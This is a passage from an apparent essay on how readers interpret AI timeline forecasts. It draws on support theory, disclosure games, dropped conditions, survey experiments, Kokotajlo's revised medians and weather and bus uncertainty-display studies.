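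Later work has found the same pattern in more practical settings. Karmarkar (2022) cites research in which listing different ways a patient might survive made survival seem more likely. In an experiment by Wisniewski and colleagues, however, mentioning unrepresentative examples of a category made the whole category seem less likely. They suggest that people interpret a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members. If so, writing that AI might be delayed "by a solar storm, a worldwide religious ban or anything else" could make delay seem less likely than writing only that it might be delayed. A more typical cause, such as a chip shortage, would be less likely to have this effect.

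The formula also requires that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%. Support theory is therefore a good guide to the direction of the effect in ordinary cases, but not to how much a particular headline will change readers' estimates.

### Why one detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is

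Adding a detail to a story can only make the story less likely to come true. AI could arrive in 2027 in many ways, and its arrival after a Chinese spy steals an American model is just one of them. Yet the version with the spy can seem more likely because it shows the reader how AI could arrive that year.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked two groups of professional forecasters and analysts at a 1982 conference in Istanbul to estimate probabilities for 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. If people are consistent, the second figure can't be higher,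 because relations are suspended in every case where both events happen. The invasion presumably gave the forecasters a reason for a suspension that was otherwise hard to imagine.

In support theory's terms, a scenario unpacks one outcome, describing it in detail, and leaves the others packed. *AI 2027* tells a story with spies, factories and elections, while "AI arrives in 2041" remains a few words with no story attached. Because the probabilities still have to add up to 100%, any probability the reader adds to the detailed outcome comes from the others. This could happen even if the reader doesn't believe any particular detail of the story.

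In the original fault-tree experiments, adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects on people's judgements. Splitting one branch into two had a clearer effect and made it seem more important. A scenario might therefore change people's minds more by presenting several distinct routes to early AI than by describing one route at length. This is only a guess, because the participants weren't reading a book-length story about their own near future.

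*AI 2027* has two endings, but both branch off from the same story after AI has already made most of its progress. The second ending helps readers imagine a different outcome once powerful AI exists, but it doesn't help them imagine that powerful AI takes until 2045. Kokotajlo and colleagues also planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. This is a more promising remedy, because a good story about slow progress would unpack an outcome that *AI 2027* did not. However, it would work only on people who read both stories, and *AI 2027* was far better known.

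A detailed forecast is more likely than a vague one to mislead readers in this way, but it is also much easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) explain in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they put a lot of effort into filling the scenario with concrete claims that could turn out to be false, which let them compare it with events less than a year later. Authors can get most of the benefits of both kinds of forecast by stating, next to the story, the probability they give to everything it leaves out.

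### What a reader can infer from silence

A reader might do better to ask why a forecaster left something out. In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom showed that silence can be very informative if the audience knows what the silent party wants. Suppose a seller can prove a product's quality, rated from 1 to 5, or stay silent, but can't lie. The seller wants the buyer to think the quality is as high as possible.

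If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume an average quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would do better to reveal their quality. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so sellers with a 3 would reveal theirs too. That would leave 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by revealing their quality, so a rational buyer would assume that a silent seller has a 1.

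Real audiences are more trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game of this kind as senders and receivers. Senders revealed good information and withheld bad. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when a sender stayed silent, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of single-date AI forecasts rarely get such feedback, because the milestone hasn't arrived and most forecasters never publish the rest of their distribution.

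Readers can't simply assume the worst about what an AI forecast leaves out, because "the worst" depends on what they think the forecaster wants. Someone who thinks the forecaster wants to frighten the public or attract investors should suspect that the forecast omits a large chance of late arrival, while someone who thinks the forecaster wants to seem respectable should suspect that it omits a large chance of AI next year. We can't tell from Milgrom's argument which of them is right.

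His argument also assumes that the seller knows the product's quality and can prove it. A forecaster may not have worked out a probability for "never", and nobody can check whether a stated 15% is what they believe.

In practice, a forecaster might leave out the tail for any of several reasons:

- They think it is too small to matter.
- They were in a hurry. Lifland and colleagues opened their November 2026 forecast by explaining that they wanted to publish quickly because the topic was urgent.
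- People who write about AI usually give one date, and the forecaster did the same.

Only the first reason tells the reader anything about AI, and its weight depends on how often forecasters who give the outcome a higher probability would also leave it out. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to give "later than 2100 or never" 5% or 25%, so the reader's average guess is 15%. Suppose also that a forecaster who gives it 5% would leave it out 95% of the time. If one who gives it 25% would leave it out only 20% of the time, the omission is strong evidence for 5%. The chance that the forecaster gives it 5% rises from 50% to 83%, and the reader's average guess falls to about 8%. But if one who gives it 25% would leave it out 80% of the time, that chance rises only to 54%, and the average guess is still about 14%.

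The second case seems closer to how people publish AI dates. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts both had long late tails, but each forecaster became known for a single year. Readers can therefore infer very little about a forecaster's confidence from a missing tail. A reader who gave "never" a 20% chance before reading the headline has no good reason to drop that possibility just because the headline omitted it. They may still have a good reason to lower the 20%, because evidence that AI is coming soon is usually also evidence that it is possible.

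An editor, rather than the forecaster, may also have left something out. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) announced in the headline of *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) that superhuman AI researchers might arrive the following year, but mentioned only in the article that the forecast assumed no significant deliberate slowdown. Anyone who took the missing assumption as a sign of the forecasters' confidence would have been mistaken, because it was left out to keep the headline short.

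### Dropped conditions

Leaving out a condition can change a forecast from "likely" to "unlikely". Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also see a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown, and think the milestone would then have only a 5% chance of arriving in 2027. The overall probability is

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 5% = 45%.

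A headline that calls arrival in 2027 "likely" is correct only if it states the condition. This can be true even if the forecaster doesn't expect a slowdown, because with these numbers any chance of a slowdown above 10% brings the overall probability below 50%.

The further the original figure was above 50%, the more likely a slowdown must be to bring the overall figure below 50%. If p is the probability without a slowdown and q the probability with one, this happens once the chance of a slowdown is greater than (p − 50%) / (p − q). The table keeps q at 5%.

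| Chance of arrival without a slowdown | Chance of a slowdown that makes arrival less likely than not |
|---|---|
| 55% | above 10% |
| 65% | above 25% |
| 80% | above 40% |
| 95% | above 50% |

"Likely" could mean any of the figures in the first column. A reader who sees only that word can't tell whether a modest chance of a slowdown would overturn the forecast or barely change it.

Dropping the condition also distorts what readers believe about the slowdown. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance of a slowdown, and thinks AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown and a 5% chance if there is one. They read "55% in 2027", see no condition, and use Jeffrey's rule to raise their overall chance of arrival in 2027 to 55%. Because they think arrival in 2027 is less likely with a slowdown, this update lowers their chance of a slowdown from 20% to about 14%. They become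 less confident that governments or companies will act, even though the forecast was conditional on no such action and gave no evidence about it. If they had seen the condition, they would have changed only their 20% for arrival without a slowdown, and their overall chance of arrival in 2027 would have matched the forecaster's 45%.

The probability lost in this way belongs to futures in which AI is delayed for political reasons. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported that members of the *AI 2027* team had proposed a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, described development taking "maybe a decade or so", when it might otherwise take a single year. If the proposal succeeded, AI might well arrive in the 2030s even though the technology could have been ready in the 2020s. A reader who forgets the condition will tend to read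 every date in the 2030s as a prediction about technical difficulty.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether two forecasters disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He presented this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, which thought it likely if there was no substantial slowdown. In the invented case, one person could hold both views. But Mowshowitz added that collective action to limit AI progress would lengthen the timelines, which suggests that his figure also assumed no slowdown. If so, the two did disagree, though perhaps by only a few percentage points.

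Publishing only the overall probability would give most readers what they think they are getting, but the forecast itself can change that probability. If a warning about 2027 persuades governments to act, and the chance of a slowdown doubles from 20% to 40%, the overall chance of arrival in 2027 falls from 45% to 35%. The forecaster would have to predict the effect of their own warning to get the number right. The separate figures, 55% without a slowdown and 5% with one, don't have this problem. Someone deciding whether to support a slowdown needs both, because the difference between them is an estimate of what it would achieve.

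## How people respond to AI dates, to revised dates and to missed ones

A reader can take the wrong probabilities from a headline without changing their worries or their politics. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how much a date for AI changes people's concerns in a survey experiment for *The Journal of Politics*, and found that moving the date made little difference. Their study is the closest to a direct experiment on single AI dates.

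### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, got no date. Each text described experts who thought AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, according to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news article from UC Merced, Menon's university. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's. They also rated how worried they were about losing their job and how strongly they supported several policies.

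According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about job loss, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

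The university's news article reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but also that only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss. These statements are hard to reconcile, so the abstract is the better guide.

A significant effect for the 2060 date alone wouldn't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. With about 610 people in each of the four groups, a group has to differ from the control group by about 0.11 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.12 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.09. Only the first effect would be significant, but the 0.03 difference between them could easily be chance. Pooling the three non-control groups lowers the threshold to about 0.09, which may be why the pooled comparison showed an effect on concern.

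Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have worked better because it seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. A participant who read in March 2024 that AI would take jobs by 2026 could dismiss the whole message, including the claim that AI could do their job. The same person might accept 2060 and start to think about their pension. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether people found the forecasts believable.

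Another possibility is that most people had already made up their minds. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". They drew on construal level theory, a psychological account of how distance in time affects judgements of risk. The usual expectation is that a closer threat feels more pressing. In other research too, making a risk feel closer didn't necessarily increase support for policies against it.

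The experiment compared single dates with each other and did not test a distribution. The three dates could all have come from one forecast, as its 10%, 50% and 90% dates. A further group that read all three dates with their probabilities would have shown whether seeing the spread affects people's responses. Menon and Zhang measured worry and policy views but not what participants thought the experts believed, so the results are compatible with participants having understood the dates perfectly or misread them badly.

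Americans' worries may also have changed since March 2024. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that American workers, on average, put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%. Someone who already sees that much risk has less reason to dismiss an early AI date.

### What people believe before they see a forecast

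Many readers start out believing that a given AI development will never happen. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* They first asked whether AI would lead to a given development, then asked those who answered yes when they expected it.

| Expected | AI does all jobs as well as humans | Superintelligence beyond human control |
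|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| In 1–5 years | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| In 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| In 11–15 years | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| In 16–20 years | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| In more than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

More Swedes expected superintelligence than expected AI that can do every job. Someone might reasonably expect the first but not the second, despite the apparent inconsistency, if they think a machine could outwit humanity and still do some jobs, such as plumbing, badly.

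Among the minority who expected AI to do every job, the most common estimate was 6–10 years, and nearly half chose ten years or less, although the paper's abstract describes this milestone as projected beyond 20 years. The Swedish public was therefore less divided over when this would happen than over whether it would. A headline giving 2030 as the date presupposes that AI will eventually do every job, which most respondents would have disputed.

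American surveys give very different results. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a median public forecast of two years until AGI and five until sentient AI. In an earlier pilot survey, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 44% chance of existing by 2027, 62% by 2037 and 83% by 2067.

Some of this gap may come from real differences between countries or definitions, but the form of the question can produce a large gap by itself. A Swede who thought AI had a 40% chance of ever doing every job had to choose between "will" and "will not", and would presumably have chosen "will not". If everyone had held that belief, the Swedish survey would have recorded 100% "never", while the American pilot would have recorded 40%. The 72% in the Swedish table is therefore a share of people rather than a probability.

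*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports the probability people gave to "never", but for a different milestone, AI that has experiences of its own. The survey covered 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The median member of the public gave a 25% chance that such AI would never exist, and the median researcher gave 10%.

Those doubts almost disappeared when respondents had to name a year. When members of the public were asked for the probability by a given year, their median was 60% by 2100. When others were asked for the year matching a given probability, their median for a 90% chance was 2075. Respondents who had to name a year couldn't answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have produced earlier and less reliable forecasts. A forecaster who names a single year similarly leaves out the chance that the event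 never happens.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked both groups to guess what the public and AI researchers would say. Both tended to guess earlier forecasts than people actually gave, though they were accurate about their own group when the question fixed the probability and asked for a year. One possible reason is that people mostly hear about the earliest forecasts, since those make the best headlines. If the same is true of AGI, readers may already assume that experts expect it soon, and they would learn little from another early date. That would help to explain why Menon and Zhang's dates had so little effect, but nobody has tested it.

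These surveys also suggest that a single date won't make every reader forget the late tail. Readers who already think AI will probably never do every job don't need a forecaster to remind them of that possibility. They are more likely to reject the forecast than to be overconfident in it. People who had no firm view beforehand and trust the forecaster are the most likely to neglect the tail.

### Eight years of one forecaster's medians

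Readers who follow AI forecasts see a series of dates, and Kokotajlo's series is unusually well recorded. The first nine medians in the table come from AI Futures Project's history of its members' views. The last comes from applying the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in April 2026.

| When he made the forecast | Median for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
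| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| November 2025 | around 2030 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 |

The early figures are rough. The group inferred the first two from his probabilities for 2040, and the November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. The twenty-year jump during 2020 therefore partly reflects a change in what he was forecasting.

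A median also moves later as time passes without the milestone. If a forecaster's curve is exponential, the median always stays the same distance ahead, so a year without the milestone makes it a year later. On a lognormal curve with a median of five years and a sigma of 1.2, the same year makes it about nine months later. On a narrow bell curve with the same median, it hardly moves, because the forecaster gave the milestone almost no chance of arriving in the first year. A reader who saw only the median couldn't tell whether a later date meant that the forecaster had changed their mind or that time had passed.

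Waiting explains only a small part of the 2025 shift in Kokotajlo's median. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the median moved later by more than two years, and on an exponential curve, nine months of waiting could account for at most nine months of that.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028, in an update that AI Futures Project subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The main evidence was METR's "time horizon", the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. He had thought the time horizon was doubling every five and a half months, and now thought it was doubling every four. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

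The August update was smaller. The group described its timelines as slightly shorter, and published 10%, 50% and 90% dates for the automated coder in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*:

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

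One of the group's new methods shows how easily such a date can move. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A present uplift of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and one of 4 would move it to about September 2027. All three starting values had some support. METR had measured uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which it thought were too low, and Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4.

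The group had two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. This agreement made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three methods. AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and new evidence surprised them badly three months later.

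### The surprise of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. According to 凤凰网, METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined score from many tests. They also guessed that by October 2026 AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

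AI Futures Project concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Progress was running about 0.9 above its old rate of 1, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, which added to the old rate gives 1.7. Five days after METR's report, the group published a new forecast. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In the new forecast, he and all his co-authors thought it would likely arrive in 2027, if nobody substantially and deliberately slowed AI development.

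Their post was titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title gives a year but no odds, and it leaves out the condition. "Looks like" expresses some doubt, but a reader can't convert it into a number. In the opening paragraphs, the superhuman AI researcher is "likely", and AI that matches top experts at virtually everything has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. At the low end of that range, the second milestone will probably *not* arrive by the end of 2027. Surprisingly, the group put a bare 2027 in a title again after the trouble over the title of *AI 2027*.

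Lifland and colleagues were much more open about how wrong they had been. Even the August version of their model that forecast the fastest progress, the one with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026.

Nobody could have worked out that figure from a median. Suppose two forecasters both had a median speedup of 1.3 for November, but one had a narrow distribution that gave a 1% chance of a speedup of 1.7 or more, and the other had a wide one that gave a 25% chance. The news would seriously embarrass the first forecaster and only mildly surprise the second, but anyone who had seen only their medians would think they had done equally badly.

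The number of years by which a median moves doesn't show how badly the old forecast missed. In April, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts moved by about a year and a half, on evidence that the group presented only as faster progress than expected. In November, the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher moved by a year or so, on evidence to which the model had given a very low probability. To measure a miss, an outsider needs the probability that the old forecast gave to what happened, so the forecaster must have already published a distribution or a model that others can run.

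The 4% figure needs some caution too. It describes the model's output, not the forecasters' own adjusted views. A model that predicts many quantities will also get some badly wrong by chance. With twenty unrelated predictions, there is a 56% chance that at least one result falls in a range to which the model gave a 4% probability.

The acceleration figure of 1.7 is also an estimate. When METR recalculated it under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI's share stays at 80%, the speedup would be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.5, and at the low end the August model might not have been wrong.

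The miss also shows why the tail of a forecast can matter as much as its centre. Only a small minority of the model's simulations in August can have matched the new estimate, but by November the group had based one of its published medians on those simulations.

### Reading a revision as a trend

When a forecast changes, people tend to expect the next change to go in the same direction. If an expert has raised a probability, for example, they expect the next estimate to be higher still. Hohle and Teigen (2015) call this the trend effect in *Forecasting Forecasts*, their study of how people respond to experts' revised estimates. After Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, a reader who followed the trend would have expected 2032 next, but the following three updates all moved it earlier.

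In theory, a good forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable. If the forecaster expects to believe tomorrow that AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, they have no reason to wait and should believe it today. Their present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later:

P(T ≤ t) = E[P′(T ≤ t)],

where T is the arrival date, P is the present forecast and P′ is the next one. A reader who expects a further move in the same direction is in effect accusing the forecaster of reacting too slowly.

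The accusation may be fair. Counting the August and November updates, Kokotajlo changed his forecast eleven times between 2018 and late 2026. A reader who guessed the direction of each change after the first from the direction of the one before would have been right in eight of the ten cases. Guessing by coin flip would do that well about once in eighteen attempts.

This is weak evidence, because the group's history may split one gradual change of mind into several steps, and the rule doesn't require half of all revisions to go each way. A forecaster can make many small revisions to later dates as uneventful months go by, and balance them with an occasional large revision to an earlier date. That might explain some of the delays in 2025, but not the run of revisions to earlier dates before 2023.

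In November 2026, Mowshowitz said he thought many of the new, shorter timelines came from people making up for earlier failures to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the faster pace for months. He also worried that some people were now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, when he considered it only a possibility.

Journalists often present a revision in either direction as a retreat. In January 2026, when the dates moved later, The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline. In November, when they moved earlier, the headline in 凤凰网 used the word 改口, which means to go back on what one has said. The summary attached to the article also understated the change, saying that the forecast for the superhuman AI researcher had moved five months earlier. The five-month figure was the group's calculation of how far the speedup from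 AI was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Weather forecasters have long worried that changing a forecast reduces trust in them, and experiments on this have had mixed results. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) found that inconsistent forecasts reduced trust, but that inaccurate ones reduced it more. In an experiment published in 2023, they had people use snow forecasts that sometimes changed to decide whether to close schools. Inaccuracy again reduced trust, but this time people trusted the changed forecasts slightly more. Burgeno and Joslyn suggested that the change may have alerted people to the uncertainty.

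If that carries over to AI, a forecaster loses less by changing a date than by keeping one that turns out to be wrong. The comparison is imperfect because people in the snow experiments soon learned which forecast had been right, while someone who watched Kokotajlo's date go from 2027 to 2030 and back has had no outcome to judge the changes by.

### When the year passes

Research on false alarms gives the clearest reason to expect people to lose trust when a named year passes. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide, over a series of nights, whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer program. When the program raised too many false alarms, people trusted it less, ignored more of its advice and made worse decisions. But slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference.

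A missed AI date resembles a false alarm if the forecaster issued it as a warning, as the *AI 2027* team did. One miss is not a series, but the greater danger may be that the public doesn't track forecasters separately. If a scenario, a company and several newspapers all name 2027 and turn out to be wrong, people could feel they have heard a series of false alarms, and might then also discount someone who had always said 2035.

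The other experiments suggest different reactions. Burgeno and Joslyn's work suggests that readers lose trust whenever the outcome is far from the forecast, whether or not the forecast was a warning. The trend effect would make readers expect the date to keep slipping, which could look like distrust even in those who still think the forecaster is doing their best. Menon and Zhang's results point to a smaller reaction, since people whose views barely changed when they read the date have little to revise when it passes.

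How much trust a reader *should* lose after a missed date depends on the probability they think the forecaster gave. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a forecaster has real insight. If the forecaster does, the chance of the milestone arriving by the named date equals the forecaster's probability. If not, the chance is only 5%, whatever the forecaster believed. Suppose the date then passes without the milestone arriving.

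| Probability the forecaster gave to arrival by that date | Chance that they have insight, after the miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 10% |

When an AI milestone doesn't arrive by its forecast date, a reader who thought the date was nearly certain should lose almost all trust in the forecaster, while a reader who knew the forecaster gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by then has learned almost nothing. Most of the damage from a missed date therefore comes from what readers believed the date meant.

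Kokotajlo's curve from January 2026 gave only about a 10% probability of arrival by the end of 2027, so an uneventful 2027 would have been only weak evidence against that forecast. It would count more against the November forecast, which gives a 35–65% probability to AI that matches top experts before 2028. The same calculation would reduce a reader's trust in that forecast from 50% to between 27% and 41%. Mowshowitz wrote that it would surprise but not shock him if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. Anyone who shares his view should wait until at least then before drawing strong conclusions.

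A detailed scenario lets readers judge a forecast, and gradually adjust their trust in it, before its date arrives. Lifland and Kokotajlo compared events in 2025 with the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August 2026 the estimated pace had risen to 70–90%. The group also listed failed predictions, including a Chinese national AI effort that hadn't appeared. Its largest error was a prediction about how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey.

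The end of 2027 won't show whether the November forecast was right if governments or companies deliberately slow AI development that year. The forecast assumed there would be no such slowdown, but the forecasters called for one. If it happens and the year passes quietly, people who remember only the title will wrongly think the forecast failed.

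## What readers gain and lose when shown more of the distribution

Readers can judge a forecaster fairly after a missed date only if they know and understand the probabilities behind the date. Psychologists have tested whether people can use such probabilities by giving some participants a single forecast value and others the same value with its uncertainty. Most of these experiments are about weather, and one is about buses. People generally made better decisions with the fuller forecast, but some displays misled them, and in one experiment seeing a small probability made them less careful.

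### Salting the roads

In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc reported that people made better decisions with a weather forecast, and trusted it more, when it included the chance of freezing. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes one such experiment. Students played a road-salting game, like the one in the research on false alarms, for 120 virtual winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to freezing, which brought a $6,000 fine. Salting was therefore cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six, or about 17%.

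Every student saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw nothing else, and two groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days in 100. The fourth group also got a computer's recommendation to salt or not, based on the 17% rule. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so luck on a particular night didn't affect the scores. The table covers the students who started with the more accurate forecasts.

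| Shown with the temperature | Average loss per night, compared with the best decisions | Trust in the forecast (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 | 2.14 |
| A recommendation | $293 | 2.21 |
| Chance of freezing, as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Chance of freezing, as days in 100 | $205 | 2.82 |

Showing students the chance of freezing cut the loss by about a third. Giving them a recommendation made no significant difference. A student who followed it every night would have lost nothing by this measure, but the students mostly didn't follow it closely enough to benefit. Some officials want this kind of advice. Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told a meeting of atmospheric scientists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information."

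The probabilities didn't help everyone. Almost half the students started with forecasts whose errors were, on average, twice as large as the other students'. Seeing the chance of freezing made no significant difference to this group's decisions or trust, even after the forecasts improved. People who have already watched several AI predictions fail may respond more like this group.

Small probabilities caused a different problem. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, just high enough to justify salting, students who saw the number salted less often than students who didn't, perhaps because 20% sounded safe. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* describes two studies of tornado warnings that compared maps showing probabilities with ordinary warnings. The maps led people to take more protective action where a tornado was more likely than not, but made little difference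 where it was less likely. The case for preparing early for AI often rests on a fairly small probability, so an official who would have started work on hearing "2030" might relax on hearing "a 28% chance by January 2029".

Combining the probability with advice seems to help. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, ran a shorter version of the game online and analysed results from 695 American adults. Again, people who saw the chance of freezing did better than those who saw only the temperature, by about half a standard deviation, and they trusted the forecast more. Those who saw only the probability still tended to leave roads unsalted when the risk was low but high enough to justify salting. Adding a recommendation reduced that mistake. An AI forecaster who publishes a 10% chance of very early arrival could similarly explain why 10% is enough to justify preparing.

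The gain in Grounds's experiment was only about $32 a night, or 3% of the average nightly cost. In an earlier online version, which paid no bonus for good decisions, the probabilities raised trust but didn't lower the expected cost of people's decisions. Grounds thinks the missing bonus may be the reason. News readers get no bonus either, so the laboratory results may overstate how much they would gain.

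### A range of temperatures

*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments in which participants saw a forecast temperature either alone or with limits that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. Those who saw the limits were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts. They also made better decisions about when to issue a freeze warning, because they could see whether freezing fell inside the range.

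In the experiment on surprising temperatures, the interval also narrowed the range that people expected. An interval for an AI forecast would probably widen it. If Ord is right that readers take "4 years" to mean three to five, an interval running from 2027 to after 2050 would make them far less certain. They would understand the forecast better, but it might not feel that way to them, and it is hard to be decisive with an interval that wide.

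### Waiting for a bus

A bus prediction resembles an AI timeline more closely than a temperature forecast does, because both concern when something will arrive. Bus apps usually give a single time. *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) proposed showing the uncertainty with a quantile dot plot, which shows the distribution as a small number of equally likely dots. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, so a rider can find the chance that the bus comes before a certain time by counting the dots before it. The dot plots made riders' probability estimates slightly more consistent than a density curve did, reducing the variance by a factor of about 1.15.

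*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) then tested whether such displays lead to better decisions. It analysed the choices of 408 online workers, who decided up to 40 times when to be at a bus stop. In one scenario, participants earned 8 coins for each minute they stayed at home watching television and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. The coins were worth real money. After each choice, participants learned when the bus had come.

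The researchers compared a single arrival time with nine displays of uncertainty, and scored each choice by its expected payoff as a percentage of the highest possible expected payoff. By the last trial, people with a 50-dot plot reached 97%, about five percentage points more than people with a single time (with an uncertainty range of two to eight points). The quality of their decisions also varied less, so fewer people did badly.

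A cumulative curve did nearly as well. The experiment's curve fell from left to right and showed the chance that the bus was still to come, because riders want to know that. Cumulative curves beat density curves and interval plots, which many designers consider easier, even though earlier research had suggested that the public would struggle with cumulative curves.

A sentence could also work, depending on the probability it gave. One version gave the most likely time and added that the bus had an 85% chance of arriving at or after a slightly earlier time. It was little better than a single time, while versions with 60% and 99% did nearly as well as a 20-dot plot. Fernandes and colleagues think any one probability suits some decisions and not others, and they don't conclude that 60% and 99% are the right ones to publish. The same is true of any one quantile of an AI timeline.

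In pilot tests, showing the most likely time next to a display of uncertainty barely affected people's performance. This is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters who want to keep a headline year and add the distribution.

However, practice may explain much of the benefit. People using the best displays improved by about five percentage points during the session, which is as large as their final lead over people shown a single time, who hardly improved. A reader who sees one AI timeline once gets no such practice. The experiment also had no equivalent of an event that never happens, because a backup bus always came.

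### Education and numeracy

Joslyn and Savelli's review reports that in the weather experiments, people with no more than a high-school education gained as much from seeing uncertainty expressed in numbers as college graduates did. This counts against the worry, shared by many experts, that only well-educated people can use probabilities. The review also describes an experiment in which Zimbabwean farmers with little or no formal mathematics chose crops and then spun a wheel marked with the chances of a wet or a dry year. Their choices improved with practice.

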